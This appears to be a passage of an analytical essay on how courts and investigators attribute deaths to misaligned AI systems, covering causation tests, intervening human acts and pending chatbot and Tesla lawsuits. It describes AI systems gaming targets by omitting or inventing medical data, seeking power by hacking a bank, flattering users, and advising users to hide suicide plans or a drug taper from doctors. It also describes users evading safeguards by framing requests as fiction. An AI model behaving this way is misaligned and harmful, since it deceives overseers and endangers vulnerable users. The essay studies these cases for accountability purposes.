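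### Chance, pre-emption and circularity

Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, consider the NESS test an improvement on the but-for test but doubt that it captures what causation is. In one of their objections, someone plants a bomb in your house that will explode when a radioactive element decays, which might take a minute or two thousand years. It explodes after five minutes. Planting the bomb obviously caused the damage, yet nothing made an explosion certain, so the planting seems not to belong to any set of conditions sufficient for the damage, as the NESS test requires. The planting does pass the but-for test, but if a neighbour had also planted an ordinary bomb that would have gone off ten minutes later, it would fail both tests.

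Puppe would count a condition as a cause if it raised the objective probability of the result, at least for partly random processes such as cancer. Wright objects that this would make anything that increased a risk a cause of the harm that followed. He also argues that the world is at most partly random and that an account based on causal laws still applies to such a world.

A simpler answer, which also deals with the neighbour's bomb, is to list the decay itself among the conditions. Nothing guaranteed that the element would decay, but once it had, the bomb and the decay together were enough to destroy the house. Without the bomb, the decay would have been harmless.

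The same approach suits AI systems, whose output varies from run to run. A misaligned grid agent might cut the hospital's line in only 45 of 100 reruns, so its disposition did not guarantee the act. But the log shows that it did cut the line that night, and the investigator can apply the NESS test from that act onwards. The test does not establish whether misalignment or an ordinary error produced the act, and the reruns can give only a probability for that.

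Fumerton and Kress also argue that the NESS test fails in some cases of pre-emption. In one example, a collapsed bridge blocks a river and delays a ship. Further upriver, another collapsed bridge would have stopped the ship anyway. Wright had argued that the upriver collapse is not a cause because the ship never reaches it. But the ship is below that bridge and has no other route. Given the laws of nature, those two facts and the upriver collapse are enough to guarantee that the ship will not arrive on time. The upriver collapse therefore seems to be a necessary element of a sufficient set. By the same argument, the attacker's timer guaranteed that the hospital patient would be dead by 2:20, although she died before the switch opened.

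Wright's reply depends on what "sufficient" means. *The NESS Account of Natural Causation* (Wright 2011) distinguishes facts that guarantee a result from facts that satisfy every condition of a causal law for that result. Under the causal law that applies here, a power cut kills by stopping a patient's ventilator only if the patient is still alive. The patient was already dead at 2:10, so the attack never met the law's conditions.

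Fumerton and Kress anticipated this reply and think it is circular. The length of a flagpole's shadow and the angle of the sun guarantee the pole's height, but the shadow doesn't cause the height. To exclude such cases, one must already know which laws are causal, but the NESS test was supposed to explain causation. Wright maintains that people learn causal laws from observation and that these laws already include a direction from cause to effect. Beckers points out that structural equations rest on the same assumption.

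The objection has force as philosophy, since Wright explains causation in particular cases by relying on general causal laws. It matters much less to an investigator, who isn't trying to define causation. Engineers know how switches cut off power, and doctors know how long a patient can survive without a ventilator. Even Fumerton and Kress accept that a test that takes such knowledge for granted may still be valuable.

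They worry less that the test counts too many causes. When a railway switchman fails to prevent a collision, for example, the test also counts Bill Gates's failure to supervise him as a cause. The remedy, as with the but-for test, is to consider only people who had a duty to act.

### How US law divides

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of US tort law, keeps the but-for test as its general rule. Section 27 adds an exception for multiple sufficient causes. If each of several acts would have been a but-for cause of the harm at the same time without the others, each is a factual cause. The exception covers both the agent's act and the attacker's when both switches open at once.

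The wording fits the other blackouts less well. Wright and Puppe complain that it does not distinguish duplication from pre-emption, and that the official comments limit it to duplication without explaining how to tell the two apart. The wording also does not obviously cover three loads, none of which was enough alone. A comment to the section extends it to such contributions, but Weigand objects to that comment specifically.

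Many courts ask, more vaguely, whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Wright and Puppe regard such phrases as labels for a conclusion the court has not explained. British courts have a similar exception for a "material contribution". In *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, West criticises this exception as so vague that judges can rely on intuition, and would like Scottish courts to consider the NESS test instead.

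West also discusses a problem that no definition of causation can solve. In *Fairchild*, a British case, several employers had exposed a man to asbestos and he developed cancer, but scientists could not show which exposure had started it. This differs from the simultaneous blackout, where the investigator knows every fact and still needs a better test of causation.

Criminal courts can be stricter, as the U.S. Supreme Court was in *Burrage v. United States* (2014). Joshua Banka had died after a drug binge that included heroin bought from Marcus Burrage. Federal law set a minimum sentence of 20 years if death "results from" the use of an illegally supplied drug. Medical experts testified that the heroin had contributed along with other drugs, but they could not say whether Banka would have lived without it, though one thought his death would have been much less likely. The justices unanimously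 overturned Burrage's conviction on this charge.

The court held that "results from" ordinarily requires but-for causation. Justice Scalia illustrated this with baseball. If a team wins 1–0 on a home run, the victory resulted from the home run, but nobody would say that about an early home run in a 5–2 win. The government had argued that a contribution to the fatal mixture should be enough. The court replied that Congress could have written "contributes to", and that nobody could say how large the contribution would have to be.

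*Burrage* does not settle how to treat a death with two causes, each sufficient on its own. The court noted that if one person fatally stabs a victim while another shoots him in the head, the stabber is generally liable for homicide. It declined to accept or reject that rule because no expert had testified that the heroin alone would have killed Banka. According to Wright and Puppe, the court in effect used the NESS approach the same year in *Paroline v. United States*. It treated each person who possessed images of a child's abuse as a cause of the victim's losses, although no single person's possession was necessary for them.

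Five states have written rules for concurrent causes into their criminal codes. Arkansas's rule, as one of its courts applied it in 1991, does not count an act as a cause if the act was clearly insufficient and other causes were clearly sufficient. That would clear the bakery, and probably also the attacker who added one of the three equal loads, since that load was not enough alone and the other two together were. If a law on AI used the words "results from", a court following *Burrage* would probably also acquit that attacker of causing the death, but the attacker could be convicted if the law used "contributes to".

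## Weighing human acts that come between the system and the death

By the tests described so far, every death has far more causes than people could reasonably be held responsible for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of England's defeat of the Spanish Armada, which probably depended on Scottish timber, Henry VIII's obesity and oxygen in the air. Similarly, the meeting of the clinic patient's parents counts as a cause of her death, because she would not have died that night if they had never met. Courts therefore apply a further limit, called proximate cause, to select the few factual causes that someone may be liable for.

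Some legal scholars regard this limit as a policy decision about who should pay. Others think it reflects causation itself, which may weaken over a long series of events or stop when certain kinds of event intervene. An investigator doesn't have to settle this, but should know that a system's misalignment may have caused a death even if a court rules that it was not a proximate cause. If it did, the death still belongs in a count of deaths caused by misalignment. The record should also describe any human act that came between the system and the death.

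### Three ways to draw the limit

One limit is foreseeability, since defendants are liable only for harm they could have foreseen. Herbosch points out that tort law requires only the category of harm to be foreseeable. This weakens the defence that an AI system's behaviour was unpredictable. The developer of the clinic's agent did not have to foresee a patient lying about her tablets, as long as it could foresee patients dying when alerts went unanswered.

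The harm must also be of the kind that made the conduct risky. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who carelessly drops a can of nitroglycerin. Dropping it is careless because it might explode. If the can instead cuts a bystander's toe and he bleeds to death, his death falls outside that risk. The clinic's patient died of an untreated heart rhythm problem, which is the kind of harm that makes closing alerts dangerous.

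Neither limit depends on how the harm came about. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a man sets a bomb against a prison wall, knowing that it will kill the guard on the other side. The fuse goes out, and a passing stranger relights it for the pleasure of seeing an explosion. The bomber foresaw the guard's death, but under the usual doctrine he did not legally cause it, because the stranger's act broke the chain of causation.

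Hart and Honoré gave the best-known account of such acts, which they described as free, informed and voluntary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a later human act breaks the chain in English and American law only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It comes after the defendant's act and contributes significantly to the harm.
- The defendant did not supply the motive for it.
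- The person intended the harm or, in some cases, was reckless about it. Carelessness is not enough.
- The person was conscious and in control of their own movements.
- No threat, emergency or legal duty forced them to act.
- The person was responsible for their actions, and not a young child, insane or very drunk.

Most people who come between an AI system and a death will fail at least one of these.

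### Four common patterns

Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends which patients can go home. Its developer trained it to shorten the average stay, and it games this target by recommending discharge for some patients who are still in danger. One is a man whose blood test suggests a clot. The system leaves the test out of its summary, a doctor approves the discharge, and the man dies at home.

The doctor's approval is a but-for cause of the death, but it doesn't break the chain, because she did not know of the danger. If the summary had included the test and she had overlooked it, her carelessness usually wouldn't break the chain either. Her act resembles the stranger's only if she saw the danger and discharged him anyway to free a bed. In that case, she might have sent him home whatever the system recommended, and if so, its misalignment would not even be a but-for cause.

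A user who tricks the system is more likely to break the chain of causation. The poisoner who disguised his request as fiction killed deliberately and for his own reasons, so he meets every condition. The developer may escape liability even if the victim would have lived had the model refused. The harm-within-the-risk test gives the opposite result, because safeguards exist partly to prevent poisonings. Herbosch also describes a disputed theory of "enabling torts", under which a careless person can be liable for making someone else's carelessness possible, though the theory is harder to apply to a deliberate killing.

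But a person can trick a system without intending a death. A teenager might use the same disguise to get instructions for a home-made firework and then die when it explodes in his hands. He meant to deceive the model but not to hurt himself, so his act does not meet the condition about intention unless a court considers him reckless.

People who act on a system's advice often don't know what makes the act dangerous. If a chatbot wrongly tells a man that a mushroom is safe and he eats it, he has chosen to eat it but not to poison himself. Suicide is harder to attribute because the person may intend to die. Attribution may then depend on whether the person acted freely and whether the chatbot supplied the motive, questions that courts have begun to consider.

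The clinic manager who ignored a warning was careless, or at worst reckless. Whether his inaction can break the causal chain also depends on where the chain starts. He ignored the warning after the developer released the agent, so the developer could argue that his failure came between the release and the death. But he ignored it a week before the agent closed the patient's alert, so his failure did not come between that act and the death.

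According to Herbosch, Tesla used a similar defence after an accident involving a semi-autonomous car, blaming the driver's negligence. Herbosch expects such arguments to matter little for AI, although English law can excuse a careless party when someone else is grossly negligent afterwards. He also thinks that accepting these arguments widely would be bad policy, because developers would gain more from designing systems that highlight the operator's mistakes than from designing safer systems.

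### When approval is a real check

Companies often put a person between an AI system and its effects to catch the system's errors, but it can be hard to tell whether that person is a real check. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a 2023 lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth by families of patients who had died. The families allege that an algorithm called nH Predict denied care that doctors had approved, and that the company knew 90% of its denials were wrong and relied on the fact that few patients appeal. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every decision.

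Even if human reviewers made every decision, they may not have been a check on the tool. A reviewer who sees only the tool's conclusion, has a minute for each case and gets into trouble for disagreeing will approve nearly everything. An investigator would want to know what information the reviewers had, how long they took, how often they overruled the tool and what happened to them when they did.

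A hospital could also test directly how well its doctors catch dangerous recommendations. Suppose it plants 50 among the discharge system's real ones, with safeguards so that no patient is sent home because of them. The doctors reject 40 when they see the full medical record, but only three when they see the system's summary. Approval based on the summary would then be almost worthless as a check. The doctor who approved the man's discharge did what nearly all her colleagues would have done, and the fault lies with the system and whoever decided she should see only a summary.

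Herbosch takes a similar view of the duties of people who use AI. A doctor who has a simple classification tool and a thorough account of its limits makes a free and informed choice to rely on it, so she should bear ultimate liability if its output proves harmful. A self-driving car can go wrong in too many ways and situations for anyone to make a fully informed choice about it, so less is required of its user. By this reasoning, a company can't make approvers responsible just by adding an approval button.

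Killoran and Park suggest that complaints can help locate such failures. They group people's reasons for blaming AI into three kinds: they don't understand how a system works, they feel they have less control, or they find a result morally unacceptable. "I couldn't change what it decided" is a complaint of the second kind, and Killoran and Park take it as a sign that the design took authority away from people. Such a complaint is a good reason to examine the approval process, but a reviewer who approved a fatal decision also has an obvious motive to make it.

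### Counting the steps before harm

In *On Defining "Killer AI"*, Summers and Coronado (2023) proposed a numerical test for whether software is directly responsible for a harm. A physical system such as a self-driving car can kill without anyone else doing anything, but software that only produces text or images needs a person to act on its output. Summers and Coronado call each such act a "reaction". Under their test, the software is directly responsible if the harm requires fewer reactions than a threshold number, which rises with the severity of the harm the software could do.

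A reaction must depend on the step before it, be necessary for the step after it, and involve a decision by someone outside the system. Tasks that people can do in any order count as one reaction. Summers and Coronado discuss an experiment in which researchers used a drug-discovery system to look for poisons, and it produced 40,000 possible chemical weapons in six hours. Someone would have to make one of these weapons and then release it before it could hurt anyone, so the harm would require two reactions.

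Their other main example is Molly Russell, a British girl who took her own life in 2017 after social media algorithms had shown her large amounts of material romanticising suicide. They count her suicide as the only reaction, because she did not choose her distress. This is sensible, since a state of mind that the system induced is a poor reason for excusing the system.

Summers and Coronado set out four levels of severity, from harm to one or a few people up to death for many. A group of developers, academics and legislators would judge each system's level. Summers and Coronado give no figures for the thresholds, but they do specify that a system is directly responsible whenever only one reaction is needed.

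Two simple cases show why that rule fails. In the first, a hospital's laboratory system meets its target for fast results by inventing some of them. It reports a false potassium level, and a doctor prescribes treatment, a pharmacist prepares it and a nurse injects it. The patient dies. All three did their jobs properly and had no way of knowing the number was invented. In the second, a man asks a chatbot for the maximum safe dose of his wife's medicine. The chatbot answers correctly and warns him not to exceed that dose, and he kills her by secretly giving her ten times as much.

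The laboratory death took three human reactions and the murder took one. If both systems are at the same level of severity, no threshold classifies both correctly. Any threshold high enough to make the laboratory system directly responsible also makes the chatbot directly responsible, and the rule about single reactions does so whatever the threshold.

A company could also game the test by requiring two more signatures from people who can't evaluate the output, which would move its system past the threshold. To prevent this, the test would have to count only the reactions of people who understood what they were doing and could have done otherwise. But it would then need the same judgements about freedom and knowledge that courts already make, and the number would add very little.

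Part of the trouble is that Summers and Coronado sum up proximate cause with the phrase "but for", which is the test for factual cause. They also acknowledge that their framework leaves some questions unresolved, including when a user's own actions become the deciding factor.

### How ordinary people judge the same chain

Jurors may have to make these judgements without legal training. Carro and Lagnado's experiments on bank hacking give some idea of how they might do it. In the basic scenario, a user named Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly", and it decides by itself to hack hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank.

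Participants were recruited in Britain and the United States through an online platform. Fifty people read the basic story. In a second experiment, about 160 people each read one of three versions that gave the AI different amounts of freedom. Brown ordered the hacking, asked only for money, or only mentioned that he wanted funds for a political campaign. In the last version, the AI inferred that money would increase its own influence and hacked the bank for that reason. Three further experiments, with about 160 people each, swapped the roles, added a careless developer, and described the AI as two connected parts.

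The table gives the average causal ratings from these four later experiments, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Story | Human | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking | 82 | 62 | |
| User asks for money and the AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 | |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | |
| AI orders the hacking and a man does it | 84 | 56 | |
| AI asks for money and a man chooses hacking | 93 | 27 | |
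| User orders the hacking after the developer ignored test results | 86 | 54 | 78 |
| User asks for money after the developer skipped tests | 38 | 73 | 82 |
| User asks for money and the AI is described as two parts | 25 | 69 (language model), 78 (tool that acts) | |

Participants rated the user higher when he ordered the crime, which fits the legal idea that a later act breaks the chain of causation only if it is freely chosen. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI as a mechanism for carrying out the user's wishes. When the AI chose the hacking itself, giving it a power-seeking goal made no further significant difference to the ratings, although pursuing such a goal is a very different fault from overreaching on a vague request.

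The role-swap shows that freedom to choose isn't the whole explanation. A man who followed the AI's order to hack the bank was rated 84, while the AI was rated 62 for following a man's order. The man was also rated higher when both chose for themselves to hack the bank, 93 against 80. Participants may have thought that a man can refuse an order more easily than an AI can, but that would explain only the first gap.

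Participants gave the developer about the same rating for skipping the tests as for ignoring their results. In the story about skipped tests, Brown also left the AI unsupervised while he went shopping, though the developer expected users to watch it. Yet participants rated him lower than in the similar story without a developer (38 against 51). Jurors may therefore be unsympathetic to a company that blames an inattentive operator. This is only weak evidence, since the two groups read stories that differed in several ways.

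Other research on blaming AI gives mixed results, so no single rule is likely to predict how jurors will react to an AI system. In the studies that Carro and Lagnado review, people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, judged AI systems and humans about equally in healthcare, and blamed a robot less than a person for the same decision in farming.

### Why intuition does not settle the standard

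Carro and Lagnado study these intuitions because decisions about legal causation often rest on common sense. Their results matter to a lawyer preparing for a jury trial, but an investigator deciding what caused a death should be more wary of them, because the ratings change with things that don't affect causation.

The last row of the table is the clearest example. Brown made the same request as before and the AI did the same thing, but Brown's average rating fell from 51 to 25 when the story described the AI as a language model directing a separate tool. A lawyer could truthfully describe most agents either way.

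The gap between ratings of cause and judgements of dependence reappears in the story where the developer ignored test results. Participants rated the user the strongest cause, at 86, but put the likelihood of the same outcome at 59 out of 100 without him and 24 without the AI.

The experiments can't show how a real jury would behave either. Participants read a short story alone, without a judge's instructions or discussion, and nobody in the story had died. Even if we knew exactly what jurors think, we still wouldn't know whether they are right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that responsibility should depend on common views about causation, any more than other natural facts depend on what most people believe about them.

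Investigators can use the role-swap to check a draft finding by rewriting it with the human and the AI exchanged, without changing what each knew or could do. If the conclusion changes, they should be able to name the fact that justifies the change.

### Whether the AI's own act can relieve humans

A developer might argue that the AI's own decision, rather than a person's act, broke the chain between the developer's conduct and the death. According to PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*, the discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, notes that defendants might present unpredicted AI outputs as intervening causes. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *AI and liability* that if courts accepted this argument, the company that made the system might not be liable for what the system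 did.

The best argument for the defence is that it would be unfair to hold developers responsible for a model's individual actions, which they do not choose and often can't predict. An employer is generally not liable for what an employee does outside the scope of the job. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *AB 316* (2025), raises the possibility that owners of rogue AI systems will make the same argument.

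A misaligned system fits the conditions for an intervening act poorly. Its harmful disposition usually comes from training, so the developer supplied something very like the motive, even if by accident. Killoran and Park argue that AI systems lack the moral understanding and capacity to make amends that responsibility requires. According to the law firm Bristows in *Can AI be sued*, English lawyers often regard AI as an instrument in the hands of a person, for instance a doctor, whose duty of care exists with or without it. On that view, the system's output isn't an intervening person's act.

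The argument from fairness is also weaker than it looks. A developer that took reasonable care is not liable for negligence, whether or not the AI broke the chain of causation, so in negligence cases the defence would mainly help careless developers. It would also reward them for having less control over their systems, since a more erratic system would be easier to present as an independent cause.

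The bereaved would then have nobody to sue. The Law Commission, quoted by the law firm Wiggin, uses "liability gaps" for cases where "no natural or legal person is liable". The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects the common law to cope well with AI in general but, according to the Law Gazette, sees a risk of such gaps where claimants must prove that an autonomous system caused the harm. One possible remedy is to make AI systems legal persons, an option the Law Commission calls "perhaps radical" in Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises "radical" option of granting AI legal personality*. A family could then sue the system, but would gain little unless the system had money or insurance.

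Courts have had few chances to rule on the question. The California committee cites a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot offered a customer a discount that did not exist. The airline in effect argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, calling it "a remarkable submission". But the chatbot had only given false information on the airline's own website, which is very different from an agent doing something nobody had imagined.

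The California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46* now bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The bill's sponsor pointed to cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025).

TechNet, an industry group, objected that the bill would bar arguments about foreseeability and user error, and so risk making companies liable without fault. The committee replied that the bill did not change the basis for liability and only removed a defence that was unlikely to succeed. According to a later analysis, the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025), amendments in September 2025 clarified the bill's effect on other defences and evidence. The final law expressly lets defendants present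 evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

Developers can therefore still use part of the banned defence. They can't plead that an agent acted autonomously, but they can offer evidence that nobody could have foreseen what it did. The committee, in its analysis of the earlier draft, had described the bill as an attempt to rule out that argument. Such evidence will do little to help the developer of a heart-monitoring agent if California's courts require only the general kind of harm to be foreseeable, as Herbosch describes. But if they require the particular behaviour to be foreseeable, a company whose system kills in a new way may still avoid liability.

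## Applying the tests to deaths already blamed on AI

Courts are already handling claims that an AI system caused someone's death. A jury has considered only the first of the five deaths in this table.

| Who died | Defendants | Status in early December 2026 | Ruling on cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naibel Benavides Leon, 2019 | Tesla | Verdict in August 2025, upheld by the trial judge in February 2026 | Yes, by a jury |
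| Sewell Setzer III, 2024 | Character Technologies, Google | Settled in January 2026 | None |
| Adam Raine, 2025 | OpenAI | Pending | None known |
| Suzanne Adams, 2025 | OpenAI, Microsoft | Pending | None known |
| Bowen Wan, 2026 | OpenAI | Filed in October 2026 | None known |

In February 2026 a San Francisco court grouped twelve suits against OpenAI so that one judge could manage them, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The group, which includes the Raine and Adams cases, had grown to 33 suits by December 1, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

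Most of the public information about the four chatbot cases comes from complaints, and the families' lawyers chose the excerpts in them. A judge who refuses to dismiss a complaint has only assumed, for the moment, that its allegations are true. A settlement doesn't establish what caused a death, because a company may pay to avoid a trial it expects to win.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which kept Autopilot's cruise control from braking.

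The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, had monitored their attention poorly and had oversold the system. Tesla replied that no car made in 2019 or since would have prevented the crash, and that McGee had accepted responsibility. The jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

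Misalignment probably did not cause this crash. In 2019 Autopilot lacked the ability to respond to stop signs, and Tesla had designed it to let the accelerator override it. An aligned substitute with the same abilities would have hit the SUV too. The plaintiffs were in effect comparing the car with a better-designed one, which might have blocked Autopilot on that road or detected that McGee wasn't watching where he was going. McGee's carelessness did not break the chain of causation, because he meant no harm.

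The case also shows how much can depend on a log. Tesla had said it could not find some of the data the car recorded around the crash, but an expert for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer.

### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. His parents allege that ChatGPT advised him on suicide, helped him write a note and kept him from confiding in family and friends, as Fortune (2025) reported. By March, he was using it for an average of 3.7 hours a day, according to PPC Land.

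OpenAI denies that it caused his death. In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, the company argued that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times and that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. OpenAI blamed any harm on his "misuse" of the product. Its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibited all users from seeking help with self-harm or bypassing safeguards. He had sometimes bypassed the safeguards by saying that his questions were for a story, an idea his parents allege ChatGPT gave him.

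To decide whether this was misalignment, an investigator would first look for what OpenAI had intended before the death. OpenAI's published Model Spec describes how its models should behave. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI instructed them not to be sycophantic or encourage self-harm.

Two of the alleged behaviours then get different labels. The first is that ChatGPT kept talking when he wrote about suicide. eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that a member of OpenAI's safety team had told the *New York Times* that the company deliberately trained it not to cut off such conversations, so this behaviour was intended, whether or not it was wise. The second is that when he wrote that he wanted someone to find a sign of his plans and stop him, ChatGPT advised him to keep it hidden. This conflicts with the Model Spec, so misalignment is a plausible explanation,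 though only reruns could confirm it.

The parents' lawyers have little reason to draw this distinction. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that their complaint blames "deliberate design choices". Proving that wrongdoing was deliberate helps a claim for punitive damages. But any ChatGPT behaviour they prove OpenAI intended would not count as misalignment.

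OpenAI's widely quoted admission that GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous" doesn't establish that the version Adam Raine used had this fault, though it may have. OpenAI was describing an update that it released on April 25, 2025, two weeks after he died, and soon withdrew. Edelson, the law firm that represents his parents, also dates the withdrawal to after his death.

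The aligned substitute would probably have encouraged him to tell his family. If he had, his parents could have stepped in. Investigators could re-run GPT-4o from that message to see how often it gives the same advice, but they can't test how he would have responded to different advice. OpenAI's figure of 100 referrals may mean that good advice made no difference to him, or that the same chatbot kept undermining it.

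### Suicide as an intervening act

Even if an aligned chatbot would have saved him, OpenAI could argue that his suicide broke the chain of causation. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as the dead person's own free act, which relieves anyone who was merely careless beforehand. They make three main exceptions:

- The defendant's wrong left the person unable to understand the act or to resist the impulse.
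- The defendant had a duty to prevent suicide, as a hospital or a jail does.
- The defendant caused severe distress on purpose. A California appeal court allowed such a claim in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960).

A California precedent helps OpenAI on the second exception. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the state's supreme court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to refer him to a professional. A chatbot's developer could argue that it owes users no greater duty than a pastor owes a parishioner. But the plaintiffs in *Nally* claimed that the pastors had done too little, whereas the Raines allege that ChatGPT actively made things worse.

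English courts are more willing to consider the person's state of mind. In *Corr v. IBC Vehicles* (2008), a man injured through his employer's negligence became severely depressed and killed himself almost six years later. The House of Lords held the employer liable because the injury had caused the depression, which had impaired his judgement. Under this approach, a family would have to show that the chatbot caused or worsened the illness.

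Words alone can be enough for a criminal conviction. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld Michelle Carter's conviction for involuntary manslaughter because she had pressed her boyfriend to go through with his suicide after he had changed his mind. The nearest equivalent in a chatbot case would be a log in which the user hesitates about suicide and the chatbot persuades him to go ahead.

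The Raines also cite a California statute that makes aiding a suicide a crime, according to PPC Land. Breaking a safety statute can itself establish negligence, a theory called negligence per se. Four of the eight complaints described in the request to group the cases use this theory, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The Raines must still prove that the breach caused the death. The statute also applies only to someone who acts "deliberately", which is hard to show if the developer never wanted the behaviour.

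Like the other rules on proximate cause, these affect who has to pay, not which deaths belong in a count.

### Sewell Setzer III

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of role-play with chatbots on Character.AI, an app made by Character Technologies. In their last exchange, a chatbot playing a character from *Game of Thrones* urged him to "come home" to it. He had mentioned suicide to the chatbot before, and it had told him at least once not to hurt himself.

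The published excerpts don't show whether his messages about suicide were still part of the model's input when it generated the last reply. A language model can process only a limited stretch of a conversation at once. If the messages were no longer included, the model lacked the information needed to interpret what he meant by coming home, and the reply was a mistake. If they were still included, the model stayed in character despite them, which could be misalignment or the role-play that the company had set out to sell.

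The company said he had rewritten some of the chatbot's replies, including the most sexually explicit ones. An investigator would therefore need logs that record whether he or the chatbot wrote each line.

A therapist diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder in late 2023, some months after he started using the app. The illness could be an effect of the app, the reason he used it so much, or both. An aligned substitute would have dropped the role-play and urged him to get help, but nobody knows whether he would have listened.

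His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies and Google. In May 2025 the judge let most of her claims proceed and treated the app as a product for claims about its design. The parties settled in January 2026, before anyone had to prove what caused his death.

### Suzanne Adams

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in Connecticut, and then himself. Her heirs are suing OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT agreed with his beliefs that she was spying on him and had tried to poison him (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*, Associated Press, 2025). OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it was improving how ChatGPT responds to signs of distress.

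If the allegations are accurate, this case is much like the sycophantic chatbot from the second section. Misalignment would then be the natural label, unless OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to agree with users in such a state.

Soelberg killed deliberately, which would ordinarily break the chain of causation, but only if he was responsible for his actions and the defendant did not supply his motive. A psychotic man may not meet the first condition. The second depends on whether the idea that his mother was poisoning him appeared first in his messages or in ChatGPT's. The full chat history could settle that, but her heirs say OpenAI has refused to give it to them. The chats that Soelberg himself had posted online contain no discussion of killing her.

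OpenAI has a stronger argument in a Florida case about a mass shooting at a university. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. If ChatGPT neither created his motive nor helped him, replacing it with an aligned system would not have changed the outcome.

The but-for question in the Adams case is harder. Press reports describe Soelberg, the killer, as mentally unstable for years, and people with paranoid delusions killed relatives before chatbots existed. If the chatbot had declined to agree with him, he might have sought help, or he might have stopped using it and kept the delusion. The law firm Hagens Berman has filed a second suit on behalf of Soelberg's estate. If both suits succeed, OpenAI will owe compensation for Soelberg's death as well as Adams's.

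### Bowen Wan

The most recent of the five cases has the best physical evidence. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old in Seattle, had taken the drug lamotrigine for epilepsy for years. When Amazon told her it was eliminating her job, she worried that the drug was affecting her speech and would hurt her in interviews. Her parents allege that GPT-4o gave her a plan to go from 400 milligrams a day to zero over about 25 days, starting on January 16, 2026. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports that they also allege ChatGPT advised her to hide the plan from her doctor at an appointment on January 29 and praised her for declining a blood test.

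She died on about February 12. According to the complaint, the medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP), meaning that a person with epilepsy died suddenly and an autopsy found no other explanation. Her blood contained 0.64 micrograms of lamotrigine per millilitre, compared with the laboratory's stated range of 3 to 14. Her parents, not the medical examiner, reportedly attribute the death to the reduced dose.

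OpenAI said she had used an older version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed him* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman responded to a Florida pastor's suit over medical advice by saying that ChatGPT "is not a doctor".

The speed of the original plan may not have been the problem. The US drug label calls for reducing the dose over at least two weeks, and the plan allowed 25 days. WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman's death* (2026) reports that the parents also allege ChatGPT later sped up the reductions and described her seizures and other symptoms as part of recovery. If so, ChatGPT gave its worst advice after signs of danger had appeared.

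Wrong medical advice is a mistake if the model couldn't have given the right advice. WPXI, citing the *New York Times*, reports that she raised concerns about the taper at least 158 times and that ChatGPT occasionally told her to talk to her doctors and trust them, so the model could evidently give the right advice. Telling a patient to keep something from her doctor is also not an error about a medical fact.

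An investigator could test this by asking the same version of GPT-4o, in a fresh conversation, whether someone with epilepsy should stop lamotrigine without telling a doctor. The investigator would then repeat the question with her conversation included, and again with her wish to stop edited out. If the model answers badly only when the conversation shows that the user wants approval, sycophancy is the better explanation. If it answers badly every time, it lacked the knowledge. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, the day after her apparent date of death, so the test is possible only if the company kept a copy.

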